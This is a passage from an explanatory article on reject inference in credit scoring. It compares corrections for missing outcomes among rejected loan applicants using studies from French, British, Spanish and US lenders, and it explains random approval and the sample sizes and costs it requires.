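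### Tests by Ehrhardt and colleagues

In the simulations described in the previous section, Ehrhardt and colleagues compared the methods by their Gini coefficient, a rescaled area under the ROC curve on which guessing scores 0 and a perfect ranking scores 1. When logistic regression had the right form, reclassification did about as well as the accepted-only model, but augmentation and parcelling did significantly worse as the cut-off rose. When the form was wrong, augmentation and parcelling fell far behind. Augmentation can in theory help when the form is wrong, but it needs overlap between accepted and rejected applicants, and the simulated lender accepted nobody below the cut-off.

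The researchers then used three sets of loans from Crédit Agricole Consumer Finance: about 200,000 made through a consumer electronics partner, 30,000 through a sports company and 30,000 through the lender's website. Between 2% and 6% of the borrowers in each set were bad. The researchers hid the lowest-scoring borrowers' outcomes in steps, until about half were missing. They fitted each model to 80% of the loans and tested it on the other 20%, repeating this until every loan had been used once for testing.

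No correction was significantly better than the accepted-only model across all three sets. The best method changed with the loans and with the share of hidden outcomes, which may explain why earlier studies contradicted one another, since they often used a single lender and a single rejection rate. On the website loans, every method had a Gini of around 0.14 or less, so there was little predictive accuracy to improve. Ehrhardt and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in a 2019 note, using two sets of loans. Augmentation and parcelling were sometimes slightly better than the accepted-only model and sometimes slightly worse, and the mixture model was worse at every rejection rate.

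These results are good evidence against using the corrections when a lender follows its scorecard closely. They are weaker evidence about lenders whose staff use private information. The researchers deliberately kept outcomes close to missing at random by hiding them according to the existing score and using that score's variables. Rejected applicants were therefore no worse than accepted ones with the same details, so the experiment's design made parcelling's factor of 1.15 wrong. A fair test of parcelling would need real rejections by loan officers, along with the outcomes that those rejections hide.

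Ehrhardt and colleagues recommend fitting scorecards only to actual loans, unless the lender has substantial information about how rejected applicants repaid or how it made its decisions. They write that, until their study, the need for reject inference at Crédit Agricole had been a matter of "personal belief".

### Modeling the decision to accept

Economists took a different approach and tried to estimate how the lender's unrecorded information affects default. James Heckman developed the best-known model of this kind in the 1970s for outcomes measured on a continuous scale, such as wages. For yes-or-no outcomes such as default, the equivalent is a *bivariate probit* model, which William Boyes and colleagues applied to credit in 1989. It has two equations:

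*A* = 1 if *γ* · *W* + *u* > 0

*Y* = 1 if *β* · *X* + *e* > 0, where the lender sees *Y* only if *A* = 1

*W* stands for the recorded details behind the decision and *X* for those that predict default. The error terms *u* and *e* represent everything unrecorded, and the model assumes that they follow bell curves with a correlation of *ρ* (rho). If a loan officer hears good news about an applicant by phone, *u* rises, which makes acceptance more likely, and *e* falls, which makes default less likely. Useful private information therefore makes *ρ* negative.

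Suppose a lender accepts half of a group of applicants with identical forms, and half of the whole group would default if given loans. If *ρ* is 0, half of the accepted applicants default, and so would half of the rejected ones. If *ρ* is −0.5, a third of the accepted applicants default, while two thirds of the rejected ones would. An analyst who knew *ρ* could calculate the whole group's default rate from that of the accepted applicants.

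Estimating *ρ* is difficult because the analyst needs a variable that affects acceptance but not default. Suppose loan officers have monthly targets, so they accept 80% of a certain kind of applicant in the last week of the month and 40% in other weeks. The applicants are no different from week to week. If the officers' private information helps predict default, the applicants they accept in ordinary weeks will default less often than those they accept at the end of the month, and the size of the difference indicates *ρ*. If the default rates are the same, the officers' information is unrelated to default.

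Without such a variable, applicants differ in their chance of acceptance only because their recorded details differ. If applicants accepted despite a low chance of acceptance default less often than expected, the officers may have picked the best applicants with such details, or the analyst may have the wrong formula for how the details affect default. Software will still estimate *ρ*, but the estimate relies on the assumed shape of the two equations and their errors, which nobody can check for rejected applicants.

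Variables that affect acceptance but not default are rare, since lenders collect information because they expect it to predict default. Banasik and Crook used four variables in their acceptance model that they left out of their default model, including time at the current address and weeks since the last county court judgment. They chose the variables for both models by stepwise regression, which drops those that add little to the prediction. A dropped variable may still affect default, and a recent court judgment seems likely to.

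Banasik and Crook also found that the bivariate probit improves on an ordinary model in only one of the situations they considered, when the lender departed from its recorded rule for reasons that affect default and are missing from the analyst's data. The model can't help a bank that followed its scorecard exactly but has since deleted one of the variables, such as court judgments, because the acceptance equation then has no error term to correlate with the default equation's. Ogundimu (2024), in *On Lasso and adaptive Lasso for non-random sample in credit scoring*, says there is still no consensus on whether such models are useful.

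### Shadow variables and the German bank

A *shadow variable* is related to default but is unrelated to acceptance once the analyst accounts for default and the other recorded details.

Suppose the lender with 1,000 applicants later learns who was behind on their phone bill when they applied. Among its borrowers, 18 of the 30 who defaulted were behind (60%), as were 57 of the 570 who repaid (10%). The lender never used phone bills in its decisions, so the analyst assumes the same percentages hold among rejected applicants. Of the 400 rejected, 80 (20%) were behind. If *r* is the share who would have defaulted, then 0.6*r* + 0.1(1 − *r*) = 0.2, so *r* is 20%. So 80 of them would have defaulted, which makes the overall bad rate 11%.

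But the method needs a variable that predicts default well. Suppose 11% of defaulters and 10% of the others had been behind on their phone bills. If 40 of the 400 rejected applicants were behind, the estimate of *r* would be 0%. With 41 it would be 25%, and with 42 it would be 50%. The variable still meets the formal definition, but the estimate would depend on chance variation in whether two or three applicants were behind.

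Bücker found this weakness in his own earlier work. In 2013, he and two colleagues used the number of months at the current address as a shadow variable to correct the German bank's scorecard. They chose it because it was the least significant predictor of acceptance (*p* = 0.939). In 2026, Bücker reproduced the published estimates almost exactly and then checked how well the variable predicted default. The test statistic was 0.33, below the minimum of 10 he would want.

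None of the bank's other 12 characteristics would have been better. Bücker found that four of the 13 might have been unrelated to acceptance, but the strongest predictor of default among them scored only 3.0. Only the credit bureau score exceeded 10, at 16.8, but it was also among the strongest influences on acceptance.

The correction therefore rests on very little information. The 2013 estimate implies that the odds of acceptance were about 939 times as high for someone who would repay as for someone with the same details who would default. Bücker's 95% range for that ratio runs from 1.6, which is barely selective, to about 630,000. He warns that even this may not be a true 95% range, because the standard methods for calculating such ranges can fail when a shadow variable is weak. His objection goes further than the usual complaint that reject inference doesn't improve a scorecard. Nobody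 can tell from these data how large the problem is, or therefore how much to correct for it.

Lending Club's 2014 applications had the same problem. All six characteristics that Bücker tested affected acceptance. The credit score was the best predictor of default, and it affected acceptance about five times as strongly as it predicted default.

Bücker proves that this is to be expected. Suppose a lender builds the most accurate score it can from a certain type of formula, and an applicant's chance of acceptance always rises with that score. Any characteristic that helps such a formula predict default will then change the score, and with it the chance of acceptance, so it can't be a shadow variable. Nor can a characteristic that the lender used only partly. In Bücker's calculations, a characteristic became usable only when its whole effect on default took a form that the scorecard could not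 represent.

For example, very young and very old applicants might both be riskier, but the scorecard misses this pattern because it adds points in proportion to age. A scorecard that gives separate points to each age band would catch it. Bücker also suggests looking at cases where the analyst wants to predict a different outcome from the one the lender predicted, such as default over a longer period, or where the lender built its score on a different population. In my phone bill example, the variable works only because the lender lacked the information when it decided.

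A lender can also ask how much its scorecard would change if its private information had only a limited effect on whom it accepted, much as Mansouri does with Γ. Bücker tried this on the bank's 5,908 existing customers, using nine scorecard coefficients that were statistically significant among accepted applicants. If the bank was at most 1.65 times as likely to accept an applicant who would repay as one with the same details who would default, the data could establish with 95% confidence the sign of only one coefficient, the one for the lowest credit bureau class. Even if outcomes were missing at random, three of the nine were no longer clearly different from zero, because a scorecard for all applicants has to cover people the loans give less information about.

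### Repayment records from other lenders

Lenders in some countries can look up how rejected applicants repaid other debts, which adds new information, unlike the other corrections. Ditrich calls these "supplemental data" methods and lists credit bureaus, insolvency registers and exchanges with other companies as sources. The analyst finds a comparable loan that the applicant took out elsewhere, labels the applicant good or bad by its repayment record, and refits the scorecard with these labels.

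Suppose 250 of the 400 rejected applicants borrowed elsewhere and 50 of them defaulted. If those 250 would have had the same outcomes on the original lender's loan, the overall bad rate is between 8% and 23%, depending on how many of the 150 who didn't borrow would have defaulted. The range is 15 percentage points wide instead of 40.

This method assumes that how a person repays one loan shows how they would have repaid another. But someone the bank turned down might default on a second lender's expensive loan when they could have managed the bank's lower payments. The 250 who borrowed elsewhere are also a selected group, because another lender approved them, perhaps using information the bank lacked. The 150 with no record may well be worse risks.

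Barakova, Glennon and Palvia (2013), in *Sample selection bias in acquisition credit scoring models*, used a nationally representative sample of credit bureau records and found that ignoring rejected applicants significantly affected the accuracy of forecasts. That is a reason for lenders to look for such records, but *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* notes that some can't afford them or have none available. Ehrhardt and colleagues say that lenders in France don't have this option.

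### Models that label their own training data

Recent methods return to filling in outcomes, but label rejected applicants more selectively. In *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019) noted that studies had found little evidence that the older corrections improved scorecards. They proposed a form of self-learning, in which a model labels some rejected applicants and the analyst then uses those labels for training. Their method leaves out rejected applicants who are very similar to the accepted ones or very different from them.

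Ribeiro and Raimundo developed a related method, *Confident Inlier Extrapolation*. It starts with accepted borrowers and repeats these steps:

1. An outlier detector learns what borrowers who repaid look like and picks out similar rejected applicants. It does the same for borrowers who defaulted.
2. A classifier trained on the current data estimates each rejected applicant's risk, and the method keeps the most confident predictions among those similar applicants.
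3. The method adds about 1,000 of them to the training data with their predicted labels, and trains both models again.

The outlier detector avoids some of the most extreme extrapolation by leaving applicants unlike any borrower unlabeled. But the labels still depend on the assumption that rejected applicants who look like good borrowers are good borrowers. If a loan officer turned them down for an unrecorded reason, the method can assign them the wrong label with high confidence.

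Ribeiro and Raimundo tested the method on Lending Club applications from 2009 to 2012 and on 307,507 Home Credit loans, some of which they treated as rejected. On Lending Club, the accepted-only model had the best area under the ROC curve in most years, but the new method was often less than 1% behind. The new method had the highest score in most years on another measure, kickout, averaged over all acceptance rates. For example, the accepted-only model might approve 100 test borrowers, of whom 10 are bad. If the new model, which also chooses from rejected applicants, drops 4 of the 10 bad borrowers (40%) and 18 of the 90 good ones (20%), its kickout is 40% − 20%, or 0.2.

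This is weak evidence that the method judges rejected applicants correctly. Kickout counts the borrowers who lose their places but doesn't measure whether the applicants who replace them would repay. The researchers also used kickout to choose which round of their own method to report, giving it ten times the weight of the ROC measure in the Home Credit tests.

Lending Club's files contain 151 details about each borrower but only nine about each rejected applicant. The researchers filled in the missing details by copying from similar borrowers, which makes rejected applicants look more like accepted ones before the outlier detector runs. Mansouri points out that even credit scores are recorded differently, with an individual score for each rejected applicant but the midpoint of a range for each borrower.

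Labels that come from past decisions could also carry past unfairness forward. Suppose a lender accepted only 20 of 200 applicants from one district, and 4 of the 20 defaulted. If a model gave the other 180 the same 20% risk, and every applicant with a risk above 15% was labelled a default, all 180 would be labelled defaults. The next model would train on 184 defaults in 200, or 92%, and the lender would probably stop lending in the district. It would never find out that most of the people it turned away would have repaid.

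Confident Inlier Extrapolation guards against this failure by setting a target for the share of defaults in each batch, 7% for Home Credit and 20% for Lending Club. The researchers tuned these percentages by hand, so they serve a similar purpose to parcelling's prudence factor. The method may also leave out people from groups the lender seldom accepted, because few borrowers resemble them.

Bücker cites a 2026 study by Scarone and Baeza-Yates in which reject inference raised accuracy over a cycle of retraining while recall collapsed. Recall is the share of actual cases of interest that a model finds, and anyone tracking only accuracy would have missed its decline. Ribeiro and Raimundo argue that their method makes credit assessment fairer and more inclusive, but they did not measure its effect on marginalized groups, which they leave to future research.

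## Studies in which rejected applicants' outcomes were known

Most tests of reject inference use only borrowers whom a lender accepted, so they can't show whether a correction is accurate for the applicants the lender rejected. A few lenders have lent to applicants they would normally reject, which lets researchers check each correction against whether those applicants repaid.

### The Edinburgh studies

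John Banasik and Jonathan Crook of the University of Edinburgh wrote several papers, including one with Lyn Thomas, about the lender that accepted nearly everyone for a period in 1997. Their data cover 12,208 applicants. They counted 4,226 of the accounts (35%) as bad because the lender passed them to debt recovery within 12 months. *Lean Models and Reject Inference* explains that the lender occasionally bore the cost of accepting poor risks so that it could build scorecards from complete data.

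As the second section reported, training without rejected applicants hardly affected the ranking at the lender's usual cut-off. The researchers attribute this to the lender not being very strict. Nearly 30% of the applicants it would normally have accepted went bad, so the scorecard trained only on accepted applicants still had plenty of bad accounts to learn from.

To find out what a stricter lender would lose, the researchers simulated one. They built a model from the 2,540 Scottish applicants to stand in for the lender's old scorecard, then used it to rank the 9,668 English and Welsh applicants and divide them into five equal groups. In the safest group 11% went bad, and in the riskiest 55%. They supposed the lender had accepted only the safest 20%, then the safest 40%, and so on. For each case they trained a new scorecard, using a partly different set of characteristics from the old one,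 and tested it on 3,222 applicants from all five groups.

Crook and Banasik measured the share of applicants whom each scorecard classified correctly as good or bad:

| Applicants accepted | Accepted-only model, tested on accepted | Same model, tested on all | With augmentation, tested on all | With extrapolation, tested on all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safest 20% | 89.3% | 70.2% | 69.8% | 69.8% |
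| Safest 40% | 83.4% | 70.6% | 68.6% | 70.2% |
| Safest 60% | 79.2% | 72.0% | 72.4% | 71.8% |
| Safest 80% | 75.4% | 72.5% | 72.8% | 72.6% |

A scorecard trained on all applicants classified 73.7% of them correctly. The strictest lender therefore lost about 3.5 percentage points by training without the applicants it rejected. This loss is substantial because approving everyone would have been right 66.6% of the time. But the lender's own test would have shown 89.3% accuracy, overstating the scorecard's accuracy by 19 points. That result is also little evidence of the scorecard's skill, because 89% of the borrowers in the test repaid and predicting that all of them would repay would have been about as accurate.

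Most of the 3.5-point loss came from a badly placed cut-off. The researchers set each cut-off so that the number of predicted bad accounts in the training data matched the actual number. A cut-off chosen for a group in which 11% go bad is wrong for a population in which a third do. When Crook and Banasik kept the strictest lender's scorecard and reset only its cut-off, using the true bad rate of all applicants, accuracy rose from 70.2% to 72.6%, recovering about two-thirds of the loss.

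Neither extrapolation nor augmentation came close to that. Extrapolation hardly changed the scorecard, and its estimate of the overall bad rate was too inaccurate to help set the cut-off. Crook and Banasik call it "both useless and harmless". Augmentation, which gives extra weight to accepted applicants who resemble rejected ones, reduced the area under the ROC curve from 0.782 to 0.737 for the strictest lender, the kind that would most want help. Its gains at milder cut-offs amounted to about a dozen of the 3,222 test applicants.

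Banasik and Crook investigated why augmentation failed. The strictest lender had 1,289 accepted applicants to train on. A model of the lender's decisions predicted that 167 of them would be rejected, and augmentation used these 167 to represent 5,157 people who really were rejected. The 37 least likely to be accepted represented 4,641 applicants. Only 17 of the 167 (10%) went bad, compared with 39% of the rejected applicants. Augmentation therefore gave extra weight to people who were predicted to be rejected but repaid like accepted applicants.

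Banasik and Crook also tried the bivariate probit model, which estimates acceptance and default together. For the strictest lender, its area under the ROC curve was 0.7844, against 0.7842 for an ordinary probit. The estimated correlation between the unrecorded influences on acceptance and default ranged from −0.01 to −0.10 across the cut-offs, too small to distinguish from zero. Their earlier study with Thomas had found a slight improvement from this model, but it became imperceptible when Banasik and Crook revised the experiment. Combining the model with augmentation gave much worse results, classifying only 56.8% of applicants correctly for the strictest lender, fewer than if the lender had approved everyone.

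These results may have occurred because the scorecard, with 26 characteristics, was already so good that it left little room for improvement. *Lean Models and Reject Inference* tests this by removing characteristics. With all 26 in the model, entered in a more flexible form than before, the strictest lender lost 5.3 points by leaving out rejected applicants, and augmentation increased the loss slightly. Simpler models mostly gave similar results, though Banasik and Crook saw a hint that augmentation may help very simple scorecards when the lender rejects most applicants.

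All of this evidence comes from one lender and one product. The strict lenders were also hypothetical, and they ranked applicants by a model. No loan officers turned applicants down after a telephone call, so the experiments are a weak test of methods designed for that situation.

### A French bank without the missing outcomes

*Reject inference in application scorecards* (Nguyen, 2016) used a much larger set of 198,587 applications from 2013, supplied by a large French consumer finance bank. The bank had accepted 56,016 of them, and 2,717 of those borrowers (5%) fell at least 30 days behind within a year. The 142,571 rejected applicants had no repayment record.

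The corrections gave very different estimates of the bad rate among all applicants. Reweighting gave 10%, parcelling 11%, fuzzy augmentation 43% and a Heckman selection model 1%. The 2,717 known bad accounts are already 1.4% of all applications, so the Heckman estimate implies that virtually none of the rejected applicants would have gone bad.

Nguyen preferred reweighting and parcelling for two reasons. First, both methods met an industry convention that the odds of repayment should be two to four times as high among accepted applicants as among rejected ones, though this convention only reflects what lenders find plausible. Second, Nguyen tested the methods on 35,726 accepted loans from the first half of 2014. The uncorrected scorecard had a Gini coefficient of 46% on the data used to build it and 39% on these later loans. The figures were 38% and 39% with parcelling, and 44% and 38% with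 reweighting. Nguyen concludes from the smaller gap between the two figures that reject inference reduces overfitting, but the gap shrank because the first figure fell. Predictions for the later borrowers did not improve. Because the test included only accepted loans, it does not show how well the methods work for rejected applicants.

### Loans approved at random in Spain

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) has a much better test, using data from Monedo, an online lender that made small consumer loans in Spain between 2013 and 2019. A loan counted as bad if the borrower was behind on payments for at least three months in a row.

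| Group | Applications | Bad rate |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the scorecard | 39,579 | 39% |
| Rejected by the scorecard | 18,047 | Unknown |
| Approved at random, without scoring | 1,967 | 66% |

The loans approved at random represent all applicants, including those Monedo would have accepted anyway, so the bad rate among rejected applicants must have been higher than 66%. The counts in the table don't reflect Monedo's usual approval rate, which was historically only 20% to 40%. If 39% of accepted borrowers went bad at any approval rate in that range, an overall bad rate of 66% would mean that between 73% and 84% of rejected applicants would have gone bad.

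Kozodoi and colleagues used the random loans to test how well a lender can estimate its scorecard's performance without such loans and, separately, how much reject inference improves the scorecard. Most studies combine these two questions.

### Bayesian evaluation

Their method for estimating performance, *Bayesian evaluation*, fills in the missing outcomes many times at random:

1. Combine accepted applicants, whose outcomes are known, with rejected applicants from the same period, in the proportions in which people really apply.
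2. Give each rejected applicant a chance of default, called the prior. The lender can use the score on which it based its decision, or score the applicant again with its current model.
3. Draw an outcome for each rejected applicant by lot. Someone with a 20% chance of default becomes a default in about one draw in five.
4. Calculate the scorecard's performance on everyone, as though all the outcomes were real.
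5. Repeat the draw and average the results until the average settles.

Suppose the lender with 1,000 applicants is considering a new scorecard that would approve 700 of them. These are 550 of its existing borrowers, 20 of whom defaulted, and 150 people it had rejected. If the lender looks only at known outcomes, it will expect a bad rate of 20 in 550, or 3.6%. If the prior gives each of the 150 a 10% chance of default, the draws will add 15 defaults on average, and the estimate becomes 35 in 700, or 5%. But if 20% of those 150 people would have defaulted, the true rate is 50 in 700, or 7.1%.

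The researchers trained scorecards on some of Monedo's accepted loans and estimated their performance in several ways, then checked the estimates against the 1,967 random loans. The performance measures included the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking, and the bad rate among the applicants whom the scorecard would approve, averaged over acceptance rates from 20% to 40%. The table gives the typical error in each estimate (the root mean squared error).

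| Method of evaluation | Error in AUC | Error in bad rate among approved |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted applicants only | 0.1234 | 3.6 points |
| Reweighting accepted applicants | 0.1277 | 3.2 points |
| Bayesian evaluation | 0.0111 | 1.3 points |

The scorecards' true AUC was about 0.80, so an error of 0.1234 is enough to make one look nearly perfect or only mediocre, while an error of 0.0111 would rarely affect a decision. Reweighting was no better than ignoring the rejected applicants, except for a small gain in estimating the bad rate. Doubly robust estimation, which combines reweighting with predicted outcomes, misestimated the bad rate by 11.7 points.

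Bayesian evaluation adds no new information about the applicants a lender rejected. Despite its name, it never updates the prior, so its result can only be as good as the scores used to set that prior. If a lender takes those scores from the scorecard it is testing, the method cannot reveal that the scorecard is wrong about rejected applicants, because it draws their outcomes from the scorecard's own predictions. The method's success at Monedo suggests that Monedo's scores predicted rejected applicants' outcomes well. Another lender would need some real outcomes for rejected applicants to know whether its own scores did too.

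Kozodoi and colleagues argue that even a poor prior is better than none. In a simulation, they deliberately made the prior worse and still got better estimates than from accepted applicants alone. But the estimate from accepted applicants was a bad rate of about 1%, when the true rate among applicants the scorecard would approve was 21%, so almost any guess that treated rejected applicants as riskier would have helped. With its ordinary prior, Bayesian evaluation was still off by 9 points.

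### Bias-aware self-learning

For training, the researchers extended their self-learning method from 2019. The new version is called *bias-aware self-learning*:

1. A program that detects unusual cases learns what accepted applicants look like and scores every rejected applicant for similarity. The lender drops the least similar, whose outcomes are hardest to predict, and the most similar, who would add little.
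2. A logistic regression trained on accepted applicants predicts the risk of a random sample of those who remain. The lender labels only the extremes. It might call the safest 2% good and the riskiest 4% bad, and it chooses more bad than good because rejected applicants are probably worse risks.
3. A stronger model, built from many small decision trees, trains on the accepted applicants and the newly labeled ones.
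4. Bayesian evaluation estimates the stronger model's performance. The lender repeats steps 2 and 3 until performance stops improving or no suitable applicants are left, and keeps the best model.

The method deliberately uses two kinds of model. Decision trees predict well for applicants like those in the training data, but they can't extend a trend beyond that data, and their predictions are too often close to 0 or 1. Logistic regression can extrapolate and makes less extreme predictions, so the method uses it for labeling.

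On the random loans, this method did better than all the alternatives:

| Training method | AUC | Bad rate among approved |
|---|---|---|
| All rejected applicants labeled bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Bivariate probit | 0.744 | 30.2% |
| Labels based on credit bureau scores | 0.798 | 25.1% |
| Hard cut-off | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Accepted applicants only | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Two-step Heckman model | 0.803 | 23.8% |
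| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

For every 1,000 loans, the new method would have helped Monedo avoid about 18 bad ones compared with ignoring the rejected applicants. Reweighting, the best of the older corrections, would have avoided about 4, and several others would have done worse than ignoring the rejected applicants. The researchers ran 100 trials and found the new method's advantage on both measures statistically significant. But every trial reused the same 1,967 random loans, so the tests probably understate how much the result could vary with other applicants.

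The method works partly by leaving most rejected applicants unlabeled. In simulations, the best versions labeled only about 3% to 9% of them. Labeling all of them made the training data match the applicant population but produced worse scorecards, because so many labels were wrong. In the same simulations, training without rejected applicants raised the bad rate among approved ones by 6 points, and self-learning reversed about a quarter of that increase.

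A Heckman-style model did better when the researchers simulated a lender whose staff often overruled the scorecard using a characteristic missing from the data. It beat self-learning when staff changed more than about 20% of decisions (elsewhere the paper puts the threshold at 25%), but predicted very badly when they changed few or none. This fits Banasik and Crook's analysis of when such models help. Monedo's decisions were fully automated, which may be why the Heckman models gained so little there. A bank whose staff decide many cases themselves might get a different result, but it could not tell from its own borrowers' records which method to trust.

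### Why better measurement paid more than better training

Kozodoi and colleagues estimated how much profit each improvement would add. They simulated loans averaging $375 at 17.33% interest, figures based on US consumer loans, and varied how much the lender loses when a borrower defaults. If it loses half of what it is owed, they estimate that self-learning adds $2.97 of profit per loan and Bayesian evaluation adds $29.27, which they describe as an improvement of 8%.

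The second figure is hard to reconcile with another in the same paper. The researchers say that Bayesian evaluation raises the return by at most 5.67 cents per dollar lent, or about $21 on a $375 loan, and that self-learning raises it by at most 2.07 cents. Better evaluation was therefore worth nearly three times as much as better training by these figures, and nearly ten times as much by the earlier ones.

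The two gains also come from different decisions. In the training comparison, the lender approves a fixed share of applicants and chooses slightly better ones. In the evaluation comparison, it uses each method's estimates to decide what share to approve, between 10% and 50%. A lender that underestimates defaults among marginal applicants will approve too many of them, and a small improvement in ranking won't make up for that. The evaluation gain disappears when defaults cost very little or nearly the whole loan, because every method then recommends the same end of that range.

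The Edinburgh data support the same conclusion without assumptions about profit. The strictest lender's scorecard ranked applicants fairly well, and most of its avoidable errors came from not knowing how many applicants were bad. A lender with limited money for collecting outcomes would probably gain more by spending it on measuring the overall bad rate than on refining its scorecard.

### Rejected mortgage applicants' other debts

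Lenders can sometimes use other records to learn about the kinds of applicants they have never approved. Crook and Banasik describe a study in which Ash and Meester looked up how rejected applicants for business leases had repaid other companies. Using this information brought the estimated share of bad cases considerably closer to the actual share at every approval rate.

In *How Costly is Noise?*, the economists Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson use this approach for US mortgages. They wanted to know whether credit scores predict default less well for some groups of applicants, and data on approved borrowers alone could give a misleading answer. Their data include credit reports for 50 million people from 2009 to 2017. They treat an application as rejected if a mortgage lender checked the person's credit and no new mortgage appeared within three quarters. They follow the applicant's credit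 cards, car loans and home-equity credit lines for 24 months, and count a payment at least 90 days late as a default. More than 90% of applicants had at least one loan on their credit report.

By this measure, the AUC of a widely used credit score was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

The economists checked their substitute on approved applicants, whose card and mortgage defaults they could both see. Counting every missed card payment caught the most mortgage defaults but also flagged many people who kept up their mortgages. Requiring a longer delay reduced the false alarms but missed more real defaults, so they compromised on 90 days. They also used changes in how readily banks lent to estimate the gaps a second way, and got 5% for minority applicants and 10% for low-income ones. The two sets of estimates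 roughly agree, which is some evidence that the substitute works, at least for comparing groups.

Neither check shows how closely the substitute matches mortgage default among rejected applicants. Being turned down can itself change whether someone pays a credit card bill, because a person who would have fallen behind on both a card and a mortgage may keep up with the card alone. The lender may also have rejected people for reasons that affect mortgages in particular, such as an unstable income that covers a card's minimum payment but not a large monthly installment. Some people counted as rejected may have withdrawn because they decided not to buy.

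A substitute gives the right default rate if two conditions hold. The lender's decision must not affect the substitute, and people with the same substitute record and other details must be equally likely to default on the loan in question, whether the lender accepted or rejected them. The second condition is the missing-at-random assumption with the substitute added as a characteristic. A good substitute makes the assumption more believable, but a lender can't confirm it from the borrowers it chose to approve. The lender could check it directly by approving a random sample of applicants and comparing how they repaid their other debts with how they repaid its loan.

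### Prices of rejected trades

Financial markets can provide a closer substitute, because a price keeps moving whether or not a particular trader buys. Kamat (2026), in *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling*, studied an automated system for trading newly launched crypto tokens. The system used seven filters to reject tokens, and a separate tracker recorded the rejected tokens' later prices. The data contain 2,997 rejections of 457 tokens over nearly nine days in April 2026.

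Only 1,455 of the rejections (48.55%) had a later price record from the tracker that named the same filter. Coverage ranged from 33% for one filter to 72% for another, so a simple comparison of the filters could mislead. According to a correction Kamat made in an October 2026 note, the tracker checked prices about every 10 minutes for at most a day, not on a fixed schedule lasting up to 8.6 days as an earlier version had said. It stopped following a rejection when the system rejected the same token again, and it started only after 731 of the rejections had occurred. These gaps came from the recording system, so a better tracker could close most of them, but better record-keeping could not show whether a loan that nobody made would have been repaid.

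Even a complete price record would not show what a rejected trade would have earned. Suppose a token costs $1.00 when the system rejects it and $1.20 an hour later, a recorded return of 20%. If few people are trading the token, the system's own purchase might push the price up to $1.12 and its sale might push the price down to $1.08, so the trade would lose money even before fees. The order might also have gone unfilled. For a small order in a busy market, the recorded return would be very close to what the trade would have earned. New tokens are harder because they can vanish from the price feed without warning. Kamat therefore reports only how prices moved, not what the rejected trades would have earned.

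## Approving some cases at random to learn their outcomes

Debts to other companies and the later prices of rejected tokens are only substitutes for the outcome a decision-maker wants to know. A lender can see the outcome itself through *random approval*, which means accepting some randomly chosen applicants it would normally reject.

Suppose the lender with 1,000 applicants picks 20 of the 400 it rejected at random and gives them the loans they asked for. Two years later, 4 of the 20 have defaulted. Each rejected applicant had a 1 in 20 chance of selection, so each of the 20 represents 20 people and the 4 defaults represent 80. Adding the 30 defaults among accepted applicants gives an estimated 110 defaults in 1,000, a bad rate of 11%.

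This is *inverse-probability weighting*, the same calculation used for owners and renters in the second section. With a lottery, the lender sets the chances of approval itself. The draw doesn't depend on telephone calls, large deposits or anything else about an applicant, so the outcomes are missing at random by design. Overlap also holds, because every rejected applicant could have been drawn.

The chances don't have to be equal, as long as the lender records them:

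1. Give each applicant a chance of approval, *π*, that is greater than zero. Applicants above the cut-off have *π* = 1.
2. Draw lots, and record each applicant's *π* with the result.
3. Make the loans on normal terms and wait for the outcomes.
4. Count each default as 1/*π* defaults, add them up, and divide by the number of applicants.

An applicant with a 1 in 10 chance of approval counts as ten people if approved and as zero otherwise, so on average they count once. For example, the lender's scorecard predicted a 10% risk for 250 of the rejected applicants and 20% for the other 150. To save money, the lender might approve 1 in 10 of the safer group (25 people) and 1 in 15 of the riskier group (10 people). If 3 people in each group default, they represent 30 and 45 defaults, or about 19% of the 400 rejected applicants. Including the applicants approved normally, the overall bad rate is 10.5%.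 Without the recorded chances, the lender would see 6 defaults in 35 loans (about 17%) and underestimate the risk of the rejected applicants, because it sampled the safer group more heavily.

Random approval fails if people interfere with the selection. If a loan officer vetoes three of 20 randomly chosen applicants as obviously unsuitable, the remaining 17 are no longer a random sample. The same problem arises if some of the chosen applicants turn the loan down because they have already borrowed elsewhere.

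### Sample size, cost and rare outcomes

Twenty loans are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% interval for 4 defaults in 20 runs from about 6% to 44%, so the bad rate of all 1,000 applicants could be from about 5% to 20%. That range is much narrower than the 3% to 43% the lender had without any assumptions, but it holds with 95% confidence rather than certainty.

To see what more precision would cost, suppose a loan earns the lender $90 if the borrower repays and loses $510 if the borrower defaults. The lender breaks even at a default rate of 15% and loses an average of $30 per loan at 20%. The table shows the results for this lender and for larger ones with the same acceptance and default rates.

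| Random approvals | Defaults | 95% interval for rejected applicants | 95% interval for all applicants | Loss on the random loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 6%–44% | 5%–20% | $600 |
| 100 | 20 | 13%–29% | 8%–15% | $3,000 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 18%–23% | 10%–12% | $30,000 |

Halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as many loans. The number of loans matters much more than the percentage of applicants approved, so a large lender can learn much more from approving 1% of the applicants it would otherwise reject than a small lender can from approving 5%.

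The lender can't know the cost in advance because it depends on the default rate the experiment is meant to measure. If 10% of rejected applicants would default, the random loans would earn an average of $30 each, and the lender would discover that it had been turning away profitable customers. If 60% would default, the lender would lose an average of $270 per loan.

Lenders need far larger samples to measure rare outcomes. To estimate a rate to within a fifth of its true value 95% of the time, a lender needs about 380 random approvals if the rate is 20% and 1,800 if it is 5%. At 1 in 1,000, it would need about 96,000. A sample of 3,000 with no bad outcomes would still be consistent with a rate of 1 in 1,000.

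### What a fixed cut-off prevents a lender from learning

*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) used figures on US FICO credit scores to test whether a lender could avoid this expense by collecting more data on the applicants it already accepts. Its hypothetical bank makes a profit if at least 70% of borrowers repay, but doesn't know what score corresponds to a 70% chance of repayment. The bank first guesses a safe cut-off, fits a logistic regression to the results, and from then on lends to anyone whose predicted chance of repayment is above 70%.

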